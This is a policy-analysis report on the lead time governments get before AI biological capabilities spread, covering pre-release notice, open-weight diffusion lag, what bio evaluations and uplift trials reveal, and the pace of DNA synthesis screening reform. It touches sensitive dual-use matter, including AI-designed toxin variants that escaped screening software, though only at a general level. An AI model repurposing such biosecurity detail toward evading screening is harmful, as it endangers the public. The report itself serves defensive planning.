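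The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training computation, or of the company learning that it will. That notice can come long before release, but it only shows that the model is large, which reveals little about its biological capabilities. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office a much more detailed report on the model's serious risks, including chemical and biological ones, but they can wait until the day they put the model on the European market. In some cases, they can submit an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later.

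### Notice for six models

The table separates the developer's knowledge from the government's. The first date is the earliest on which the public record shows that the developer knew of or expected the capability. The real date is probably earlier in most cases.

| Model | Developer knew or expected it by | Government knew | Release | Government's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 February 2025 | Before release, date unpublished | 22 May 2025 | Unknown for the test results; 87 days from a public forecast |
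| ChatGPT agent | 18 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 at the latest | 17 July 2025 | At least 29 days, from a public forecast |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 at the latest | 9 June 2026 | At least 63 days, from a related model |
| GPT-6 Astra (hacking only) | 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 at the latest | 3 September 2026, to selected customers first | At least 27 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Before 1 September 2026 | US before launch; UK AISI had no access | 1 September 2026, to approved partners only | US unknown; UK none from testing |
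| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October 2026 at the latest | Date unpublished | 17 November 2026 | Unknown; SecureBio had 22 days |

The first two cases are the most relevant to biology, and both began with a public forecast. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, released in February 2025, Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards in May because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological threshold. According to the Opus 4 system card, American and British government testers examined the model before launch. The published account doesn't give their start date, so they could have had the actual results a few days or several weeks before release.

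In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, which it defines as giving meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. The post did not name a model or a launch date. Twenty-nine days later the company released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, treated it as High. BrainAI Pro reports that UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May, in work that covered ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. If the institute had ChatGPT agent itself on 1 May, it had 77 days' notice, but the summary gives no starting date for each model. The institute also mainly tested whether the safeguards held, which a tester can learn without learning much about uplift.

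Fable 5 has the longest notice in the table from a model that already existed, largely because of worry about the hacking skills of a closely related model, Mythos Preview. Without that worry, governments probably would not have had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. Biological testers could have used those weeks just as well as cyber testers. But if Mythos Preview had been equally good at biology and ordinary at hacking, testers would not have had that time unless Anthropic had withheld the model because of its biology skills.

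The Fable case also shows that public release is not always final. According to ministers and peers in Hansard, Fable and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide by 16 June, a week after the launch, following an American government order. A government willing to use its powers can interrupt access to a closed model, which may give it preparation time that it did not get before the launch. Such an order would not affect existing copies of an open-weight model.

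GPT-6 Astra raised concerns about hacking rather than biosecurity, so it is useful here only as an example of how much notice governments get. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began the rollout two days later. A government relying on these announcements therefore had 27 days' notice that Astra might have the capability and two days' notice that OpenAI believed it did. An agency that needed certainty before spending money would have had almost no time to prepare, though agencies with their own access to the model may have become confident earlier.

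These cases suggest that governments could get much of the notice they lack from information companies already have. A developer that tests a model regularly during training could share the results weeks or months before launch. Those results would be too rough to justify ordering a vaccine, but they might justify starting a budget request or meeting with DNA suppliers. The executive order comes close to this by letting developers ask about models still in development, but it is voluntary and covers only hacking.

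### Adding the diffusion lag

The second part of the lead time runs from a model's public release until open-weight models catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other fields. Neither group measured the lag for biology.

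With that caution, adding the notice to the lag shows roughly how long a government has between learning of a capability and facing a version that no developer can restrict. The table counts a month as 30.4 days.

| Notice before public release | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 22 days (SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.7 months | 7.7 months |
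| 30 days (the executive order's maximum before partner access) | 5.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 63 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 6.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 90 days (the draft order) | 7.0 months | 10.0 months |

With the notice periods seen so far, notice and diffusion lag together give a government roughly five to nine months. Notice makes up only about a tenth of that total in the least favourable combination and a third in the most favourable. The government gets the rest, the diffusion lag, even without a briefing before launch. An attacker's preparation time would add to the total, as in the inequality.

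The upper end is probably too high. Both lag estimates compare models by release date, but rivals keep working while a developer holds back a finished model. If an open-weight equal of Fable were due four to seven months after Mythos Preview appeared in April, rather than after Fable's release in June, governments would have four to seven months in total instead of the six to nine in the table. Withholding the model would have given them two more months of notice before release but shortened the lag after it by the same amount. In practice, withholding might add some time, because rivals can't learn from a model's answers until it is public. Early testing that doesn't delay a model's launch avoids this problem, because the government learns sooner and no one's release date changes.

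The lag is also shrinking. Since 2025, the lower end of UK AISI's range for hacking has fallen by two months and the upper end by three, and both drops are larger than the 30 days the executive order offers. If biology followed the same pattern, governments could have less time to prepare even if they negotiated better access every year.

The lag may differ in biology. A developer can leave dangerous biological material out of an open-weight model's training data, which may lengthen the lag by making the model worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. Practical biological skill may also be harder to reproduce than coding ability, because a computer can check code immediately. But open-weight models can work with specialised biological tools, many of which are already free to download. A design tool that its makers publish openly on the first day has no diffusion lag, and under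 present arrangements a government would usually get no advance notice of it either.

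## What does a pre-release test reveal about biological risk?

Getting a model some weeks before launch helps a government only if testing reveals something that bears on a decision. Testers have four main ways to find out what a model can do in biology. They ask it written questions, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, set it multi-step tasks to do alone, or give it to people and measure how much it improves their performance. Trials with people come closest to measuring what a health agency wants to know, but there is rarely time to run them before a release.

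### Question sets and the Bio Capabilities Index

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in specialised laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% within their own specialisms. Such tests are good at showing change because testers can put the same questions to every new model. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, points out that companies could once treat a score below expert level as evidence of low risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't establish danger the way a low one could help rule it out.

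SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several tests into a single score. The tests range from helping with laboratory problems to writing code that runs laboratory machines. Scores have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have made them refuse risky questions.

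The score is useful evidence for a minister who wants to know whether the threat is growing. It is much less useful for choosing a particular defence, since two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. A fall in the score could also come from either a weaker model or stricter refusals. A planner would need the separate results behind the score, along with a version of each that excludes refusals.

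Models look less capable in tests built from ordinary laboratory records. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave each AI agent the records that scientists had when they made 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked it to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice usually couldn't. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks and one attempt at each.

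In November 2026 OpenAI published a 100-task test of how well agents interpret routine laboratory data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says OpenAI created the test because older ones often use images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

### Agents and red-teamers

Agent tasks measure whether a model can carry out work rather than describe it. Chan and colleagues report that every agent did better than the median human expert on ABC-Bench, a set of such tasks that includes designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly. These results matter because the agent replaces some of the skill a user would otherwise need, but they are weaker evidence of what someone without a robot could do.

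An agent's abilities also depend on the software around it. Chan and colleagues note that added software can let a model give help it would not give alone, and METR expects that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model most useful. A test at launch can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the model. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to examine agents together with the biological tools those agents can operate, because the combination may have abilities that neither has alone.

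In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and judge how much the model helps them. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this method lets them follow up weak answers, change direction and notice when a plan is incoherent. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the results, the model tended to overcomplicate experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anthropic also ran a trial in which PhD biologists without weapons expertise wrote plans with and without the model. No participant produced a plan that the graders considered both much improved by the model and credible in practice.

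A finding of that sort is more useful to a planner than a percentage because it identifies what still holds an attacker back, which here was a lack of judgement more than a lack of knowledge. But red-teaming relies on a few people's skill and opinions, and another team might get more out of the same model. The details are also the least safe part for a developer to publish.

### A trial in a real laboratory

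The best evidence on practical work comes from the randomised trial of 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people the internet and 77 people the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with objectives but no instructions. The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus was a research tool, not a pathogen.

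Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Nine successes are very few to draw conclusions from. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

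Most of the other results leaned in favor of the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Because the researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Multiplying the estimate across the three tasks in the core sequence would also be misleading. It would imply that AI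 nearly tripled the chance of completing the sequence, but the researchers used the same model to estimate that gain at only 1.32, again with a wide interval.

The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help more.

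### Why scores rise while novices still fail

Benchmark scores and the trial's results are compatible because a benchmark tests what a model answers when an expert has framed the question, while the trial tested what a beginner could get out of a model and then do by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work is also hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

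Novices fail to use some of a model's capability even before lab work begins. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-only tasks. These novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices wrote poor prompts or overruled good answers. The evidence is weaker than the 4.16 figure implies, because only ten people did most of the written tests, but the lower bound of 2.63 on the gain is still hard to dismiss.

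The models made mistakes too. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations and notebooks to re-examine a planning step in the DNA task that needed no laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 members of the AI group had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 members as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

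Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, though no one can know how many of the people who got bad advice would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

Experts have done badly at predicting practical results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters to predict the trial's outcome. The median guess was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the true figure, and the virologists' median was 40%. A health official reading benchmark scores before a release would be making a similar guess, probably with less expertise. After learning the result, the forecasters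 expected a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. They made that estimate before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and it may now be too low.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and such trials are hard to fit around releases. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the 2025 trial, notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. The final session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later, in February 2026. The estimated diffusion lag is about as long, so a government that waited for such a result might not get it until an open-weight model of similar ability was already available. METR proposes running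 trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check what the quicker tests mean.

The human trials that developers run before launch are smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported such a trial by July 2025. In its trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can show whether a model improves a written plan, but it doesn't test whether anyone could carry the plan out.

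### How developers word their findings

A developer has to use this mixture of evidence to decide on safeguards. Its published wording usually describes that decision, and describes the threat only indirectly.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers planning trials, red-teaming, virology tasks and several question sets. After these tests, the company still could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent was also precautionary. Both decisions were sensible for a company deciding how to protect a product, because applying safeguards unnecessarily does much less harm than wrongly leaving them off. But a health agency can't read either decision as a finding that the model gives dangerous help.

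Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background create, obtain and use known weapons. It describes a CB-2 model as one that could replace or greatly speed up the rare experts that a well-funded team would need.

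Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An official who was told only that the model had not reached CB-2 would miss that warning.

The CB-1 verdict is also less definite than it sounds. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The company can apply safeguards as if the model were dangerous while remaining unsure whether it is.

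Cards for less capable models contain even less that a planner could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mainly concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons to be "limited", and added that this was uncertain. Neither conclusion would help a vaccine buyer choose between vaccines or a surveillance planner decide which tests to add or where to put them.

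Since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its evaluation policy. An overall judgement probably reflects messy evidence better, and SecureBio agrees that dangerous biological ability is unlikely to appear at a single clear threshold. But the change may make it harder for an agency to tie a budget or an emergency plan to a developer's threshold, because the trigger would be less definite.

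### What each agency would need to know

The table lists what different officials would need to know about who could use the model, which stage of the work it helps with, and whether the threat comes from known or novel agents.

| Who decides | Type of actor | Stage of work | Known or novel agents | What tests supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening officials | Which customers need closer checks | Whether the model helps before an order is placed | Whether lists of known sequences are enough | Partial evidence on all three, mostly from computer tasks |
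| Vaccine and drug buyers | Which agents are realistic for that actor | How soon an attack is plausible | The pathogen, or at least its family | A broad division into known and novel; seldom a pathogen |
| Respirator buyers | Little needed | How soon an attack is plausible | Not needed | Whether the risk is rising, but not by how much |
| Surveillance planners | Likely place and scale of a release | How soon an attack is plausible | Whether to rely on targeted tests or metagenomic sequencing | A broad division into known and novel; nothing on place or scale |
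| Police and intelligence agencies | Lone attacker, group, insider or state | Which activities to watch for | Useful but not essential | Whether novices or experts gain; nothing on intent |

Tests are most informative about which stage of work a model helps with. Good results can distinguish help with planning from help with troubleshooting, and both from success in the lab. Tests only partly show which types of actor a model would help, because testers usually study novices or individual specialists. Chan and colleagues point out that an organised group can pool skills, and that an insider may be able to bypass checks that would stop a stranger. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run than trials with novices, partly because there is no established protocol to grade them against.

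Chan and colleagues want testers to report uplift separately for each group of users, and separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, practical work and recovering from failure. Developers could do some of this with data they already collect. The results would help police and screening officials a good deal, but a vaccine buyer would not learn from them which disease to prepare for.

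A confidential briefing could be more specific than a public model card. Developers withhold some details with good reason, since a list of the pathogens a model knows best would help an attacker. Government testers could see those details, which is an argument for giving them access. But the results would depend on which questions the testers chose. Many established tests concern viruses, so a high score might reflect the choice of questions as much as the likely threat. An attacker's choice of agent also depends on their motive and on what they can obtain, neither of which a test of a model measures.

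### Tools outside the tests

The threat of novel agents depends heavily on biological design tools, many of which come from universities and research institutes that have no agreement with a government tester. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 tools from an analysis that also examined 57 leading tools in detail. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The analysts found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

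Testing a design tool before release can also miss abilities that others add later, though this is less of a problem for closed models. The makers of Evo 2 left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability through further training. An evaluation of the original model would not have measured what the altered version could do. Chan and colleagues say that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation. If that changes, the first sign could well be an academic paper instead of a confidential test at a large company.

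Testing general-purpose models still gives governments some indirect warning. A government that tests a new agent with the leading open tools can learn whether the agent makes those tools easier for non-specialists to use. It would learn less about whether AI lets skilled people cause more harm than they could before, because that may depend on a tool the government has never tested.

### What a vague warning can justify

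Officials need much less detail to invest in agent-agnostic measures such as respirators and metagenomic sequencing. They could reasonably fund both after learning only that attacks were becoming easier. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, similarly says that nobody knows exactly how fast biological AI will advance or who will exploit it first, but that there is time now to build preventive infrastructure.

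This is a good reply to the complaint that test results are too vague. But an official who doesn't have to identify the pathogen still needs to know how far the risk has risen in order to decide how much to spend.

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much a test result could matter. The median respondent put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did.

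Suppose that a stock of respirators would prevent $100 billion of damage (an invented figure) in such an outbreak. The expected benefit for that year would be $300 million before the striking trial result and $700 million after it. The result would change the decision to buy the stock only if the annual cost fell between those two amounts. A programme costing $200 million a year would be worth buying even without the result, and one costing $1 billion would not be justified on these grounds even with it. The stock would also help in natural outbreaks, which makes it more likely to be a *no-regret measure*, one worth its cost whether or not the AI threat arrives.

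The measures that a vague warning best supports are often ones a government already had good reason to buy. The warning can still matter if it restarts a stalled programme or leads a finance ministry to pay for a larger stockpile.

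## How long does it take to tighten DNA synthesis screening?

The time it takes to tighten screening depends on what has to change. Software makers once fixed a serious weakness in their screening programs in about two weeks. The US government will have taken 29 months to replace its screening rules for publicly funded research with stricter ones. Congress has not yet passed a law covering every supplier.

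### How a supplier checks an order

A scientist who sends a DNA sequence to a supplier usually has the DNA within days, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Screening has to fit into that time without annoying the customer.

Software compares the order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for further review. The supplier also checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* lists the main questions: whether the institution is legitimate, who the customer is, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. An order that is routine for a vaccine laboratory could be alarming from a buyer with no laboratory.

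If the software flags an order, someone on staff has to identify the sequence and decide whether the customer may have it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* that this takes the time of "a highly-paid employee". The price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly the same, so screening takes a growing share of what a supplier earns on each order. Software that flags more harmless orders raises that share further.

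The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. The supplier may also report the customer to the authorities. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes American health department guidance that asks everyone involved in transferring a sequence of concern to keep records.

Almost none of the flagged orders come from attackers. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, says in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. With so few real attempts to learn from, suppliers have to look for weaknesses by testing their own systems.

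Someone also has to decide which sequences the software should flag. Government lists generally name organisms and toxins, not the sequences that make them dangerous. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, therefore built a shared database of sequences, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to work with outside experts on a curated list. After a warning about a new kind of sequence, experts would have to go through this sort of process before any supplier's software could screen for it.

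A government that wants better screening can encourage better software, make screening a condition of public money, or require it by law. These changes depend on different people and take very different amounts of time.

### Repairing the software

The best evidence on screening software comes from a project that began at Microsoft in October 2023. While preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, one of its scientists, used freely available protein design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of a known toxin, entirely on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then tested their screening software on these versions, and it missed almost all of them. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*,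 puts the share that escaped at up to 100%.

The US government learned of the problem almost immediately. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, read the paper at the workshop and advised the researchers not to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Horvitz said on a Microsoft podcast that he also contacted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A biosecurity official there called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the software industry's term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

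Wittmann says on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first repair within a week or two. But it had been designed around a single toxin, and nobody knew whether it would work for others. Horvitz and Wittmann brought in suppliers, screening companies and the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and organised the work like an emergency response to a computer security flaw.

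The larger group generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and sent them to four developers of screening software. The original tools varied widely in how many designs they flagged, and some flagged very few of those that seemed most likely to work. Science News reports that after repairs, the tools missed about 3% of the variants. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) gives a similar figure of a few percent for each tool.

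In about July 2024 the group told IGSC members about the weakness and where to get the updated software. The consortium has more than 40 members in 10 countries. A preliminary paper followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), on 2 October 2025.

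The project therefore has several lead times, depending on what counts as finished:

| Stage | Date | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, and first warning to the White House | October 2023 | — |
| First repair, for one toxin | Within one or two weeks | Up to 2 weeks |
| Suppliers worldwide told of the broader repair | About July 2024 | About 9 months |
| First public paper | December 2024 | 14 months |
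| Full paper in *Science* | October 2025 | 24 months |

The time the broader repair took is the most useful figure for planning. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work, which roughly fits the dates in the table. The two-week figure is encouraging, but it covers a narrow fix and comes from someone who worked on it.

Most of the remaining time went into deciding what to publish. Some advisers wanted full openness so that other researchers could build on the work, while others feared helping an attacker. *Science* rejected an early version because it was too vague to reproduce. The team eventually agreed that IBBIS would hold the sensitive data and share it only with approved researchers. The argument lasted more than a year, but it did not delay protection because suppliers already had the fixes.

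### How much the repair achieved

The detection figures don't show how many toxic proteins the software missed, because nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. Some of the missed designs may have been harmless. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a later laboratory study with harmless proteins as reassurance. That study suggests that the tested design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the repaired software.

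The repairs have also lasted reasonably well. In a harder test published in July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues found that two of the four repaired tools performed strongly without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. But the researchers expect current methods to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that can judge what a sequence does, and say none is ready for suppliers to use. Diggans would like the whole exercise repeated every six months.

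It is harder to tell how many suppliers installed the repairs. Microsoft says suppliers adopted them globally and the researchers delayed publication until adoption was widespread, but it gives no count. Better screening software would not have helped suppliers that didn't screen their orders.

### What the case shows about early warning

This is the closest real example of private knowledge giving biological defenders a head start. They completed the main fix in the 14 months between the discovery and the first public paper. If Horvitz and Wittmann had published in October 2023, attackers could have read about the weakness before any supplier had fixed it.

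However, the example only indirectly supports briefing governments about unreleased models. The design tools were already public, so the government had no advance notice of the capability. The secret was a weakness in the screening software. A briefing that a coming model scored well on biology questions would not have told suppliers which part of their software to fix.

Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness because they tested the AI tools and the screening software together. If suppliers or software makers took part under confidentiality, government testers could do the same with an unreleased model, which would produce a warning specific enough to act on.

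Officials also played a fairly small part in this case. They advised secrecy and joined the discussions about publication, but private companies found the problem, made the repairs and distributed them. For a software weakness, telling the people who maintain the screening tools probably matters more than telling a health minister. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS wants permanent arrangements that let AI developers pass such findings to defenders before publication.

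### Making screening a condition of public money

Better screening software helps only if suppliers use it. For most of the history of gene synthesis, American suppliers have decided for themselves whether to screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when researchers chemically synthesised a virus, and describes what followed as a series of reactions by government and industry.

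The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft voluntary guidance in November 2009 and received 22 responses, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). It issued the final version within 11 months. HHS did not revise the guidance until 13 October 2023, exactly 13 years after the final version, when it issued *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Voluntary guidance can be fairly quick to write, but suppliers did not have to follow either version.

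The government then used its research funding to promote screening. In April 2024 the White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden had requested in his executive order on AI. Laboratories that received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

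Suppliers could choose their own screening software and largely vouched for their own compliance. The requirement for laboratories to check their suppliers was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. That gave everyone almost exactly a year to prepare.

Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the order called for a version with enforcement. In a notice in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promised an update once the new version was available, which took a year and a half.

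| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP releases the framework |
| 26 April 2025 | Laboratories' duty to check suppliers due to start |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 tells agencies to revise or replace the framework |
| Early August 2025 | Deadline for the replacement |
| 13 October 2026 | Stricter screening due under the 2024 framework |
| 5 November 2026 | White House issues the replacement, NSTM-6 |
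| October 2027 | NSTM-6 due to be in full force |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement policy came 15 months after its deadline. The policy takes full effect 29 months after the order.

### The tightening that nearly arrived

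The 2024 framework had set 13 October 2026, about two and a half years ahead, as the date for stricter screening. Suppliers would then have to check shorter stretches of DNA and look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. Better biological design tools make this kind of change necessary.

As the October deadline approached, suppliers had little idea how to comply. The government had promised guidance but still hadn't issued it on 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. It was also unclear how much force the framework still had. ChinaTalk says the Trump administration scrapped it the year before, but Ram treated the deadline as real, and the supplier Eurofins Genomics told customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* to expect stricter requirements.

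The White House replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline. Its replacement, NSTM-6, keeps the requirement to check shorter sequences and makes NIST responsible for defining sequences of concern. Much of the tightening therefore remains, but suppliers may not have to comply fully until October 2027, a year later than planned.

Software was probably not the main cause of that delay. Wittmann and colleagues note that all four tools in their study had already proved able to check unaltered sequences at the finer level. More time might have helped with the harder scientific problem of judging an unfamiliar sequence by its function. But suppliers also lacked the official instructions, and a warning about a new AI model would not have provided them.

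### What NSTM-6 requires

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another organisation, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also write the standards, maintain the official list of sequences of concern, and test software and suppliers by imitating attackers. That should be much better than having suppliers vouch for themselves. Screening companies will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

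A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also makes compliance relevant to the government's payment decisions for the purposes of the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen every order, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private customers has little financial reason to start. A later administration could also revise or abandon the policy without congressional approval.

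NIST's workload could cause further delay. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the policy came without enough money for them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the funding would arrive. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers and thinks some of the policy's key terms are still vague.

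### Where the 29 months went

The government spent 18 months replacing the framework and then allowed 340 days to phase in the new one. If officials had met their August 2025 deadline and allowed the same phase-in period, NSTM-6 would have been in full force by about July 2026, 14 months after the order and 15 months earlier than under the actual schedule.

A warning might in principle have saved some of that time, because officials were deciding what to do, not waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. But ignorance does not seem to have caused the delay. The president had already signed an order about this specific measure, and the administration included synthesis screening in its AI Action Plan that summer. According to ChinaTalk, the administration then largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity until public events, such as the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, renewed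 interest in AI risks.

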